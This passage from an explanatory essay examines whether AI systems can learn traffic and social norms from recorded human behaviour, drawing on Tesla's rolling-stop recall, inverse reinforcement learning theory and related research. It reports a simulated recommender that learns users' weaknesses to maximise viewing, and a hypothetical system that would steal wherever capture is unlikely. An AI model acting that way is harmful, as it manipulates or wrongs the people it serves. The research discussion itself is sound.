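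Tesla's engineers had earlier written the same habit into the software by hand. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), a filing with the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, describes a "rolling stop" function that Tesla released in October 2020. It let cars roll at up to 5.6 miles per hour through junctions with stop signs on every side. It worked only if the driver had switched it on, every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 miles per hour or less, and the car had a clear view and detected no moving cars, cyclists or pedestrians nearby. In January 2022, after two meetings with the regulator, Tesla recalled 53,822 vehicles, although it knew of no crashes or injuries caused by the function.

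Engineers had designed the rolling stop that led to the recall, so a model had not learned it from data. But the recall shows how much easier a behaviour is to remove when engineers have programmed it. Tesla disabled the rolling stop with one software update, whereas to make version 12 stop fully, it had to train the system against nearly everything its drivers had demonstrated at stop signs.

Regulators have continued to find fault with how FSD behaves at junctions. Fortune (2023) reported that when Tesla recalled another 362,758 vehicles in February 2023, the regulator's examples of unsafe behaviour included failing to come to a complete stop. In October 2025 the regulator opened a broader investigation covering about 2.9 million vehicles. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people.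 Most involve cars that entered a junction against a red light or moved into a lane for oncoming traffic. By December the regulator had 62 complaints, and in NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) it asked Tesla to explain, among other things, how its traffic light and stop sign control works.

The investigation was still open in March 2026, when Electrek counted it as one of three into FSD. In October 2026 the regulator began to assess a petition's allegation that Tesla's roughly 1,000 robotaxis exceed the speed limit in school zones (NHTSA, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026).

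None of these documents gives imitation of human drivers as a cause, and it is unlikely to explain the most common reports. Few people drive into oncoming traffic. Some of the cars that ran a red light had first stopped completely and then driven on while it was still red, which sounds more like a failure to read the signal than a habit learned from people. Imitation would better explain the behaviour described in Jalopnik's *Tesla Deploys 'Mad Max' Mode, Immediately Triggers NHTSA Investigation*, where cars in a more aggressive mode sped and failed to stop at stop signs. But Tesla might also have chosen that behaviour deliberately, as it did in 2020. The cause is also unclear for a fatal crash in New Jersey in July 2025, in which a Tesla ran a stop sign. Lambert (2026), in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, found that Tesla had told the regulator its driver assistance was on, but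 that does not establish why the car failed to stop.

### How different faults change the model

A record of behaviour can mislead a model in several ways, and fixing one fault may not fix another. People may make systematically bad choices, and a dataset may leave out part of a society, but a record of ordinary driving can mislead a model even without those problems.

**Common violations** shift what the model treats as normal. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (Bogdoll, Nekolla and colleagues, 2022) measured how closely drivers in six American cities kept to two rules, using a large dataset from the driverless-car company Waymo. A driver who obeyed a rule completely scored 1. The average was 0.967 for speed limits, the score for driving at 31 mph in a 30 mph zone. The average was 0.867 for keeping a safe distance, the score for leaving a gap of 2.6 seconds where the rule requires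 three. More than half of the drivers kept the full distance, but a maximum entropy model matches averages, so if it has a feature for distance, it will expect drivers to follow a little too closely.

Whether that is a fault depends on what people approve of. Bogdoll and colleagues say that society accepts slight bending of traffic rules but not strong violations. If so, the norm differs from the written rule, and a model that drives at 31 may be following the norm. The same could be true of rolling slowly through an empty junction, but Tesla's figure of 0.5 per cent measures only what drivers do, not how many of them mind. The recorded speeds also don't show how much speeding people accept.

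**Measurement errors** often weaken a preference without reversing it. Suppose 90 per cent of drivers stop at a junction. A model trained on accurate camera records would give stopping an advantage of ln(90/10), or 2.20. If the camera's software misreads one car in ten, whether or not it stopped, it will count 82 per cent as stopping, and the advantage will fall to ln(82/18), or 1.52. Errors in a single direction can reverse the preference. If the software mistook 60 per cent of full stops for slow rolls, it would count only 36 per cent of drivers as stopping, and the model would learn to prefer rolling through.

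Bogdoll and colleagues found a one-sided error in the Waymo data. Some scenes showed two vehicles overlapping, which their method counted as extreme tailgating, although no driver had done it. Engineers can estimate and correct errors like these by checking a sample of scenes by hand, which doesn't require any view about how people ought to drive.

**Unrecorded circumstances** can make good behaviour look bad. For example, a police officer might wave traffic past a stop sign for part of the day. Of 1,000 drivers, 200 roll through on the officer's signal and the other 800 stop, so all of them behave properly. If the dataset does not record the officer's presence, the model learns the same advantage for stopping at all times, ln(800/200), or 1.39. This advantage is too small for ordinary hours, when every driver stopped, and has the wrong sign while the officer is on duty, when drivers should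 go through.

*IGDrivSim* (Grislain, Vuorio and colleagues, 2024) defines an imitation gap as a difference between what the demonstrator and the learner can perceive. In one experiment, a demonstrator that always knew where the goal was took the direct route to it through a maze. A learner that could see only the squares around it copied these routes but never learned to search for the goal, because the demonstrator had never needed to search.

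Grislain and colleagues also trained simulated cars on about 150,000 recorded scenes of human driving and limited what most of the cars could perceive. Cars that saw only four metres around them left the road in 7.2 per cent of test scenes. Adding a penalty for collisions and for leaving the road reduced this to 4.3 per cent, although about 24 per cent of scenes still had a collision. For cars that received everything in the dataset, the penalty reduced collisions from 22.2 to 21.2 per cent of scenes. The researchers note that even these cars lacked information a human driver might use, such as the sound of traffic.

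**Rare situations** give the model too little evidence. If four drivers in a dataset meet a funeral procession and three of them wait for it to pass, waiting has an estimated advantage of ln 3, or 1.10. But the standard error is 1.15, so the true preference could easily be the opposite. With 400 drivers in the same proportions, the standard error would be only 0.12. More data helps with rare situations, but not with common violations.

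A model can learn rare events poorly even from a huge dataset, because training usually minimises the average error over all of it. *RedLight-VLA* (Sudhakar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in a model that imitates human drivers, using a small language model to predict the car's path from camera images. Hard braking made up about 1.5 per cent of the frames in the driving logs, and pulling away from rest about 2.8 per cent. A model can therefore predict most frames well and still brake too late.

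They made two changes. First, they gave more weight to frames in which the recorded driver braked or accelerated in certain ways, such as braking harder than 3 metres per second squared. The largest weight was 15 times the normal one. If every hard-braking frame received it and all other frames kept the normal weight, hard braking would rise from 1.5 to about 19 per cent of the total weight. Second, they added rule labels, so the model also had to predict the colour of the traffic light and the position of the stop line. The car's existing perception software produced these labels.

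| | Imitation only | With rule labels | With labels and weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed the line at a red light | 7.3% | 6.8% | 6.8% |
| Stopped wrongly at a green light | 3.2% | 4.0% | 3.9% |
| Speed error at the stop line (m/s) | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.71 |

This is a modest improvement. The full method crossed the line at red slightly less often but stopped at green slightly more often. Sudhakar and colleagues give no margins of error, and they compared predicted paths with recorded ones without letting the model drive. Predicted positions also improved about as much away from traffic lights as near them, so much of the gain probably had little to do with traffic rules. Recorded human driving was the standard throughout, so a predicted path counted as crossing at red only if the recorded driver had stayed behind the line.

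**Forbidden acts** may be missing from the data because people obey the norm against them. Sudhakar and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot produce a behaviour that is absent from the logs. Learning that such a behaviour is wrong is no easier. Arnold and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to learn not to stab anyone, and argue that norms exist partly so that nobody has to learn such things by trying them.

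What a model learns about an act that nobody performs depends on how the modeller built the model. Suppose a maximum entropy model has a feature for driving on the pavement. The model always gives the act some probability, so fitting keeps lowering the feature's score until it reaches a limit set by the modeller. Without such a feature, the model may score driving on the pavement highly as a quick way past a queue. Adding a feature for every conceivable act would not solve the problem, because the model would learn to avoid acts that are merely odd, such as walking backwards to work, just as strongly.

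ShopWorld has the same problem if the shop improves its security. When the chance of being caught is 50 per cent, stealing earns only 10 on average, so every shopper pays the 30 dollars and the film contains no violations. The film fits a reward function that includes an objection to theft as well as it fits the shoppers' actual one, in which theft matters only because of the punishment. An AI system that maximised the shoppers' function would steal in any shop where the chance of being caught was below 30 per cent.

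### Filtering, weighting and adding rules

To keep a model from learning from bad examples, a developer can train it only on good ones, but must first decide which examples are good. Tesla Oracle (2023), a fan site, reported Musk's view that Tesla's Full Self-Driving system needed data from good drivers, and that Tesla had to curate the training data.

At Elluswamy's rate, about 50 of 10,000 drivers at stop signs stop fully. If the developer keeps the 5,000 smoothest drivers, and they roll through as often as everyone else, only about 25 of them will have stopped, which is still 0.5 per cent. Choosing drivers who have never crashed would not help either, unless they stop much more often than others. Removing unusual trajectories relies on the majority behaving well, and here it would remove the 50 drivers who stopped.

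The developer could instead keep only those 50, but that means deciding beforehand that stopping is right. Even then, some of them may have stopped because a pedestrian was crossing, and a model trained on them could learn to stop for pedestrians but still roll through empty junctions.

A gentler method is to keep everyone but give better demonstrators more influence. The model is then fitted to a weighted record, in which a trajectory with weight 3 counts as if three people had produced it. At the invented junction, where 80 drivers rolled through and 20 stopped, giving each of the 20 a weight of w changes the result to

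$$R(\text{stop}) - R(\text{roll}) = \ln\frac{20w}{80}$$

With a weight of 1, stopping has a disadvantage of 1.39, as before. With a weight of 4, stopping and rolling are equal, and with a weight of 36, stopping has an advantage of 2.20, the same as in the interviews. A developer can get any answer by choosing the weight, and nothing in the film is a reason to prefer one weight to another. If software works out the weights from the film, the developer must still choose how it ranks drivers. Those who roll will rank higher if the software ranks drivers by how quickly they get through the junction, or by how closely they agree with the majority.

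Ranking demonstrations works better when the standard comes from outside the recorded behaviour. Bogdoll and colleagues describe earlier research that rated demonstrations against traffic rules supplied in a formal language, so that a system could learn mainly from the demonstrations that met a set standard. The researchers tested this in small experiments they designed themselves. Yang and colleagues also used an outside standard in their game of pedestrians and cars, where their own scoring rule determined which encounters were successful.

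The weights in *RedLight-VLA* depend on how rare a manoeuvre is, not on how well the driver performed it. They can increase the influence of braking on what a model learns, but a driver who brakes hard after looking at a phone gets the same extra weight as one who brakes for a child. Sudhakar and colleagues also set the thresholds by hand, which is a judgement about which rare events matter.

The rule labels give the model facts about the road, such as the colour of the light, but the model learns how to respond to them from the recorded drivers. This works if those drivers usually stop at red. If most of them drove through, the labels would help the model do the same more reliably. Similarly, labelling every stop sign in Tesla's data would not by itself make a car stop, because nearly all the labelled examples would show people rolling through.

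To change that, someone has to say what the driver should do. Grislain and colleagues did so with simple penalties for collisions and leaving the road. They also cite Vuorio and colleagues' result that closing an imitation gap always requires prior information about the desired behaviour. In Tesla's case, regulators specified the behaviour by insisting that cars stop.

Arnold and colleagues propose writing norms down explicitly and letting the system maximise its reward only among the actions that best satisfy them. In ShopWorld, a rule against leaving with unpaid goods would make buying the best remaining option, since it earns 30 and leaving empty-handed earns nothing. The rule would work whatever the chance of being caught, even though every recorded shopper had stolen. But the people writing the rules have to get them right, including the exceptions. For example, a car that always stopped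 at stop signs would disobey a police officer who waved it through.

The demonstrations are still useful. The rule "stop at the sign" is much shorter than a full description of good driving, and it leaves out how early to brake or how to judge a gap in the traffic. A car could learn those skills even from drivers who roll through stop signs, as long as the instruction to stop comes from someone else.

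## Can the demonstrators' values be separated from their mistakes?

People hurry, forget things and act on false beliefs, so what they do is not always what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that nobody can separate people's values from their mistakes using behaviour alone. A developer who does not want to write every rule by hand therefore cannot rely on a model to learn drivers' values and discard their mistakes using only a record of what they did.

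### One action, three explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as a reward function and a planner, which is a rule that turns a reward function into behaviour. A perfectly rational planner always picks the action that brings the most reward. A realistic human planner would include haste, forgetfulness and every other bias. An observer sees only the behaviour that the two produce together and cannot work out either one from it, just as someone who knows only that the product of two numbers is 12 cannot tell what the numbers are.

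Suppose a driver rolls through a stop sign at an empty junction. At least three combinations produce this behaviour:

| Driver | Reward for rolling | Reward for stopping | How the driver chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Takes the action with the highest reward |
| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Takes the action with the lowest reward |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Rolls, whatever the rewards are |

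The rational driver wants to roll. The anti-rational driver would rather stop but always picks the worse action, and the indifferent driver wants nothing and rolls almost by reflex. All three look the same on film, but an AI system trying to give each driver what they want should roll for the rational driver, stop for the anti-rational one, and could do either for the indifferent one. Since the indifferent driver's actions don't depend on rewards, we could assign that driver any other reward function and the behaviour would be the same, so the film doesn't rule out any reward function.

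The usual IRL formula avoids this problem by assuming that the temperature is positive. At the invented junction, where 80 drivers rolled through and 20 stopped, a temperature of 1 gave rolling a reward advantage of 1.39. A temperature of −1 and a *disadvantage* of 1.39 fit just as well:

$$\frac{P(\text{roll})}{P(\text{stop})} = \exp\left(\frac{-1.39}{-1}\right) = 4$$

A negative temperature describes people who usually choose what they like least. Hardly anyone would believe drivers behave this way, but film of their driving doesn't rule it out, so the modeller has to do so beforehand.

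### Why more data does not help

Suppose the same driver stops when a pedestrian is crossing. The rational explanation assigns a reward of 1 to stopping in that situation and 0 to rolling. The anti-rational explanation assigns −1 to stopping and 0 to rolling. The indifferent driver has another reflex. Each explanation can be extended in the same way to fit every later observation.

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, so more observation would not help. This makes the problem worse than the earlier uncertainty about whether a stop-sign rule applied at night. A few nights of film would show whether drivers stop after dark, but not whether those who stop want to.

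An AI system that doesn't know the reward function can't rely on caution either. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the system does, there is some reward function under which its shortfall from the best result is at least half that of the worst possible behaviour. They see their result as an instance of David Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without extra assumptions. Here, the "ought" is what the person wants and the "is" is what the person does.

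### Why the simplest explanation does not help

Scientists also face many hypotheses that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann test whether the same preference can separate values from mistakes. They use a standard measure of complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function.

Any combination of planner and reward function that fits the person's behaviour can reproduce it by running the planner on the reward function. A program for the combination therefore can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. Suppose that shortest program is a million bits long. The rational explanation adds an instruction to give a reward of 1 to whatever action the program takes and 0 to every other action, and another to pick the action with the highest reward. These might take a few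 hundred bits. The anti-rational explanation also needs a couple of minus signs, and the indifferent one adds hardly anything to the program. All three are therefore about as simple as an explanation of this behaviour can be.

A realistic explanation has to reproduce the same behaviour and specify where the person goes wrong and by how much. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this takes a lot of extra information. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of human error would have to include the size of every such effect. This part of the argument is a conjecture, and someone may find a compact theory of human error.

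But they also prove a result that would hold even after such a discovery. If the sign of every reward in the realistic explanation is reversed, and the planner reverses the signs back before it chooses, the behaviour is the same and the program is barely longer. We therefore can't use simplicity to tell a sensible reward function from its opposite.

Program length depends on the programming language, and a contrived language could express the realistic explanation in a single symbol. But somebody would already have to know that explanation to design the language.

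### How much damage a wrong assumption does

IRL methods get around the theorem by assuming a planner. The assumed planner will never match real people exactly, so we need to know which mismatches matter. Skalse and Abate (2023) answered that question for the standard planners in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assuming unlimited data.

If a method assumes that people always choose optimally, any departure from that assumption can make the learned reward function wrong. A method that assumes people plan noisily, with a temperature setting how random their choices are, tolerates much more error. Its learned reward function still recommends the right actions if, in each situation, people take every action at least occasionally and the best one most often, even if their mistakes don't follow the assumed formula. To rank all policies correctly, and not only find the best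 ones, the method must be right about everything except the temperature.

This helps only a little with learning norms. At the invented junction, stopping was the best action by the drivers' own standards, but most of them did not stop. A faithful model also has to rate poor conduct, so finding the best policy is not enough.

Slightly wrong assumptions can also produce a badly wrong reward function. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measured the error in a learned reward function on a scale from 0, when it ranks all policies correctly, to 1. They proved that a tiny mistake about how much people discount the future, or about how actions lead to outcomes, can produce an error of about 0.5, which means that the learned reward function is nearly unrelated to the true one.

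A loan shows how a wrong assumption about discounting can distort the values a learner infers. Suppose someone can receive 990 points now in return for paying 10 points at every later step for ever. If points at each step count for 99 per cent as much as those at the step before, the payments are worth 990 in total and the offer is worth nothing. If they count for 98 per cent as much, the payments are worth only 490, so the offer is worth 500. A person who discounts at the second rate will accept eagerly. A learner that assumes the first rate will attribute this eagerness to a separate liking for the offer, worth 500 points. Doubling the sums doubles the error, so it has no upper limit.

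Skalse and Abate also proved that nearly identical behaviour can come from nearly opposite reward functions. Noisy drivers stop 50.025 per cent of the time if stopping has an advantage of 0.001 over rolling, and 49.975 per cent of the time if it has a disadvantage of 0.001. No realistic amount of film would be enough to tell these cases apart. Getting a near tie wrong usually does little harm. But drivers with strong preferences may also split almost evenly if they choose carelessly, and then the mistake would matter.

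Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more optimistic in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, though they also construct a bad case. They show that when actions vary continuously, as steering angles do, a person can choose almost exactly as the method assumes and still lead it to infer a badly wrong reward function. But this person has to behave oddly at precisely the actions that happen to be in the dataset, for example by steering strangely at 3.2 degrees and normally at 3.1. Hong and colleagues think such people are unlikely to exist.

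They then prove that, under certain conditions, the error stays in proportion:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\,\mathbb{E}\,[D]$$

Here θ\* is the list of numbers that defines the true reward function, and θ̂ is the learned list. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the gap between how people choose and how the method assumes they choose. The constant c is larger when behaviour responds more sharply to changes in the reward. Halving the gap halves the maximum average error. The main condition is, roughly, that once raising a reward has made an action less attractive, raising it further never makes the action more attractive again. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task that violates this condition, even though it seems natural.

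They tested the idea on simulated agents who had to choose between a nearby resting place and a more valuable goal beyond pools of lava. Some agents underestimated how often they would slip, and others gave too little weight to the future. In both cases, small biases led to small errors in the inferred reward. They then asked ten people to play a game of landing a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. A learner that assumed expert piloting inferred the wrong landing spot, but its error shrank steadily as the researchers made its model of the pilots more accurate.

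This is encouraging, though the learner had to infer only one number, the position of the pad. Skalse and Abate object that two reward functions can be close together as lists of numbers and still rank everything in opposite ways. They also point out that Hong and colleagues assume a single reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true. Norms are harder to infer for another reason. The experimenters knew the crashes were mistakes because they knew where the pad was. Nobody knows in advance whether a driver who rolls through a stop sign is making a mistake, because that is part of what the model is supposed to find out.

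### Misjudging what people could have done

A method can also infer the wrong values from someone who chooses perfectly, if it is wrong about which options that person considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy design catches the eye, and never notices a cheaper, larger packet. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both will infer that the shopper prefers flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

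The same error can lead a learner to infer the reverse of a norm. Suppose the residents of a narrow street think it best to use the car park, worse to park on the pavement, and worst to block the road. One week the car park is shut, and everyone parks on the pavement. A learner that treats the car park as open will correctly infer that residents prefer the pavement to blocking the road, but will wrongly infer that they prefer it to the car park. If the learner also leaves out the option of blocking the road, it compares only the pavement and the car park, and ranks them in the opposite order to the residents.

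Freedman and colleagues simulated errors of this kind in small grid worlds and measured how much reward a robot lost because it had the wrong list of the person's options. The average loss was 2.06 when the robot's list included a best option that the person lacked and left out some that the person had. It was 0.23 when the list included that best option and everything the person could do. When the person had the best option and the robot's list included it, the average loss was close to zero, and some errors increased the robot's reward. Each average comes from only 24 cases, and a few very large losses account for most of the 2.06 average. Still, the results support the researchers' advice to assume that the person had too many options rather than too few.

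People may also lack information or be working towards something the data does not show. In a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who walks to a café that has already closed. A learner that assumes the person knew it was closed will infer that they wanted a walk. They also describe someone who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on the hundredth. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks will predict 99 per cent of the days correctly. A model with the right goal but small errors about how people pursue it may predict less accurately, so choosing the model with the best predictions could mean choosing the wrong values.

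They also simulated Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last day. After six days, a learner that assumed Alice was rational apart from random noise inferred with high confidence that she did not care about the task. A learner that allowed for procrastination never reached that conclusion. Allowing for a bias can therefore help a great deal, but here the researchers specified the possible bias in advance, and the learner only had to infer whether it applied.

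### Learning the mistakes as well

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 try to learn people's biases from data. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, studied simulated drivers who overlook part of what is on the road. One tended to ignore ice and drove over it. Standard IRL assumes that the driver sees everything, so it could explain this behaviour only by inferring that the driver liked ice. Even when the researchers let it adjust the driver's randomness and discounting, the driver it produced was erratic and sometimes failed to reach the destination.

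Their own method recovered the strength of several attention biases from the equivalent of 12 minutes of driving in scenes from Waymo's data. It was less accurate about biases that would have serious consequences, such as ignoring parked cars, because the need to avoid a crash outweighed them. But the drivers were all simulated, and the method inferred what they overlooked by assuming their reward function was already known. Someone looking for norms has to infer the reward function itself. *More Than Irrational* (2025), which infers the limits of a user's memory, also depends on prior knowledge, because it needs an accurate model of the user's environment.

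Economists have long faced the same difficulty when they infer preferences from choices. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, calculate that a person's rewards, beliefs and discount rate amount to 211 unknown numbers when there are ten situations with two possible actions in each. A complete record of behaviour determines only ten numbers, one for how often the person takes a given action in each situation. Researchers have to fill the gap with assumptions. In one study of professional tennis, they could infer what servers believed about their chances because it was reasonable to assume that the servers wanted to win.

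Another common solution is to assume the value of one action in each situation and calculate the rest from it. Rawat and Rust warn that if the assumed value is wrong, the model can fit the behaviour perfectly and still have the wrong rewards. A modeller can always get a perfect fit by setting each action's reward to the logarithm of its probability. At the invented junction, this gives −0.22 for rolling and −1.61 for stopping, which again differ by 1.39. Such a reward function only copies the behaviour, like the one in the rational explanation.

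Even a modeller who knows exactly how people choose cannot fully recover their rewards. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that different rewards can produce the same behaviour, because later costs can cancel a bonus for reaching a situation, as in the loan with the correct discount rate.

Some researchers collect better evidence instead. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a method for identifying what people may have neglected in their demonstrations and collecting new ones in which they are asked to pay attention to it. The method assumes that people chose more carefully in those respects and that their underlying reward function stayed the same. If somebody asked drivers to pay attention to stop signs, more of them would probably stop. This might reveal what they had valued all along, or it might be a response to being asked.

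*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) deals with biased comparisons by changing how rational each answer is assumed to be. It criticises earlier methods for giving less weight to every answer to a misleading question, including answers from people who were not misled. But identifying those people requires some idea of what a good answer looks like.

### Knowing people's weaknesses but not their values

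A method that learns people's biases well might be dangerous if it does not learn their values too. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, illustrate this with a simulated system that recommends one video a day out of 1,000. Some features of each video appeal to the user's preferences, such as its genre or story. Others work on the user's weaknesses, such as cliffhangers. The probability that the user watches to the end is

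$$P(\text{watch}) = e^{-\Delta_R^2 - \Delta_p^2}$$

where Δ_R is the distance between the video and the user's preferences, and Δ_p is the distance between its tricks and the user's weaknesses. Both matter equally to whether the user keeps watching, but only a match with the user's preferences does the user any good. The value of watching is 10 − 100Δ_R², where zero is the value of doing something else. A video at a distance of 0.3 from the user's preferences is therefore worth 1, and one at a distance of 0.4 is worth −6.

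Users finished 77 per cent of the videos from a system that had full information about them and was designed to maximise viewing, but the average value to them was about −2.4. They finished only 46 per cent from a system that chose what they would like best, but the average value was about 3. Among the systems that maximised viewing, one that started with information only about users' preferences did the least harm at first, and it became more harmful as it learned their weaknesses. One that started with information only about their weaknesses did the most harm at first.

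Gorman and Armstrong conclude that it is better for an AI system to learn values directly than to learn biases and deduce values from behaviour. Their simulation only partly supports this, because they built in both the system's aim of maximising viewing and the assumption that tricks are worth nothing to the user. Their advice is also hard to follow with behavioural data, because learning values from behaviour requires some assumptions about people's mistakes. But the simulation does show that a partly successful attempt to learn both values and biases could be worse than no attempt, if the system learns the biases first.

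A system that knows people's values can still be dangerous. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that if it served an irrational person's preferences as well as possible, it would take decisions away from that person.

### Assumptions about what is normal to want

People work out what others want every day, and they often agree. Because their theorem applies to people too, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that don't come from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions because they concern what people are likely to want and what counts as a reasonable way to pursue it.

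In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice is playing poker with Bob and calls his bet with a very strong hand. She may want to win the money. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want him to win, and have concluded from his confidence that his hand is even better. Her decision is rational either way, although the two aims are opposites. We could learn more by watching what she does when she knows Bob's cards, but Armstrong and Mindermann reply that we already make a great many normative assumptions when we interpret other people's behaviour. For example, we would assume that Alice isn't trying to get what she wants least.

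Gorman and Armstrong give more examples of these assumptions. One is that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults at you is probably angry, and that this is not a good thing. Others are that moral values matter more than tastes, and that an idealised version of a person's preferences should leave out their unconscious prejudices. They think a full list would be too complex to write by hand, and that programmers may include some of these assumptions without noticing, for instance when they correct "obvious" errors in the data.

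Some normative assumptions would help a model learn a society's norms without presupposing what those norms are. Suppose a hedge hides a stop sign and most drivers go straight past it. If we assume that people's choices reflect their values better when they know the facts, we can cut the hedge and film the junction again to get better evidence of drivers' values. We can do this without assuming anything about whether drivers ought to stop.

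We could also assume that people value their time equally wherever they are. Suppose rolling through saves three seconds, and drivers' choices between toll roads and free roads show that a second is worth 1 unit of reward to them. At the invented junction, rolling had an advantage of only 1.39, although the time saved was worth 3. Something must therefore have counted against rolling:

$$3 - 1.39 = 1.61$$

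So even footage of a junction where 80 per cent of drivers roll through could contain evidence of an objection to rolling. But some of the 1.61 might be fear of a fine or a crash, and the estimate is only as accurate as the assumption about time.

But this objection fails because rolling through still saves the driver three seconds. To conclude that stopping is better, the model would have to treat the time saved as something that should count for much less, or not at all. A driver who rolls through to save time has not necessarily made a mistake. The shoplifters in ShopWorld also got what they wanted. Even if a method removed every error from such records, it would show only what people want for themselves, not what they approve of. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) makes the related criticism that IRL reveals people's preferences but not what gave rise to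 them.

A modeller could therefore turn the drivers' 1.39 in favour of rolling into a preference for stopping only by assuming much of the norm itself, for example that safety rules matter more than convenience. That assumption is reasonable, but the modeller would not have learned it from the drivers.

Such assumptions also vary between societies. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. A modeller from a country where drivers treat stop signs as optional might study film from one where nearly everyone stops, see the full stops at empty junctions as excessive caution, and remove them from the data as mistakes.

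## Can a reward function express a norm?

A model could get a society's norms wrong if its reward function could not express them. This could happen even if everyone in the record kept every norm and made no mistakes, and the record were as long as the modeller wanted. Arnold and colleagues, who invented ShopWorld, also give an example in which IRL fails although the demonstrators behave perfectly.

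### Two norms at one roundabout

A shuttle bus that runs between a station and a hospital through a roundabout has the same structure as their abstract example. Under the first norm, a bus that has been at the station must go to the roundabout and then to the hospital. Under the second, a bus that has been at the hospital must go to the roundabout and then anywhere but the hospital.

| State | Place | Possible actions |
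|---|---|---|
| s0 | Station | a0: drive to the roundabout |
| s1 | Roundabout | a1: exit for the hospital; a2: exit for the station |
| s2 | Hospital | a0: drive to the roundabout |

A driver who follows both norms repeats the sequence a0, a1, a0, a2. The correct exit at the roundabout alternates because it depends on where the bus has come from, which the state does not include.

An ordinary reward function scores each step by the current state, the action and the state that follows. The best totals the bus can get from the two exits are then

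$$Q(a_1) = R(s_1, a_1) + \gamma V(s_2) \qquad\qquad Q(a_2) = R(s_1, a_2) + \gamma V(s_0)$$

Here V is the best total reward from the next state onwards, and γ sets how much later rewards count. Neither exit's total depends on where the bus has come from. If the hospital exit's total is higher, it is higher on every visit, so the best policy is always to take that exit. If the totals are equal, alternating is one of the best policies, but so is every other pattern of exits.

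Arnold and colleagues say that a policy with one fixed action at the roundabout breaks the norms half the time. That is right if we check the action against each step of the correct sequence, but a bus that drove this way would do worse. If it always took the hospital exit, it would deliver its first passengers correctly and then bring everyone who boarded at the hospital straight back there. A bus that chose at random would fail half the time, and this is roughly what a maximum entropy model would learn from flawless drivers. Such drivers take each exit equally often, so the model would give neither exit an advantage (ln(50/50) = 0).

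Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, proved that such cases exist for several kinds of task, including rankings of trajectories. One of their examples has the same structure as a norm of equal treatment. Suppose a clerk must treat two similar applicants alike, either approving both (AA) or refusing both (RR). If the reward for each decision does not depend on the other decision, then

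$$R(AA) + R(RR) = R(AR) + R(RA)$$

because each side adds up the same four rewards. The two fair outcomes therefore cannot both score higher than the two unfair ones.

Abel and colleagues also drew random sets of acceptable policies in small simulated environments, most of them with four states and three actions. Nearly every condition they tried produced some sets that no reward function could express. The problem therefore also arises outside contrived cases, though a random set of policies is not much like a norm. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) extends the analysis to tasks with several objectives or risk aversion, and derives the exact conditions under which a step-by-step reward can express them.

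### Giving the model a memory

The obvious reply is to add the bus's last stop to the state. The roundabout then becomes two states, and rewarding the correct exit in each makes alternating the best policy. But the modeller has to know what to add. Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018), in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, argue that knowing which parts of the past matter to a norm is virtually the same as knowing the norm. This claim is too strong, because a modeller can record the last stop without deciding whether passengers should travel onwards or back, and then learn that from the demonstrations.

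Recording everything doesn't solve the problem either. If the state listed the last 20 exits, the roundabout would become about a million (2²⁰) states, and the model would have to learn the right exit separately in each. With a complete history, the bus would never be in the same state twice, so what the model learned in one state wouldn't help in the next.

Kasenberg and colleagues tested IRL on a norm about consent. A simulated robot had to care for a patient from the moment the patient consented until the patient withdrew consent. At each step, the patient had a 10 per cent chance of giving either signal. The state included the current signal, if any, and whether the robot had just given care, but not what the patient had last said. In each of 500 trials, the robot trained by IRL did the wrong thing in 30 to 70 per cent of steps.

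This is weaker evidence against reward functions than it seems. A robot that obeys each new signal and otherwise repeats its last action will keep the norm perfectly, and the state contains all the information it needs. Rewarding exactly those choices would make this the best policy. The learner probably missed this policy because its reward function had one feature for each of the six states and none for actions. With such a reward, the same action is best in every state, so the robot either always gives care or never does.

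A learner might also work out for itself what to remember. Kasenberg and colleagues accept that a recurrent neural network, which carries information from step to step, could do this, but they object that people would find its memory hard to interpret.

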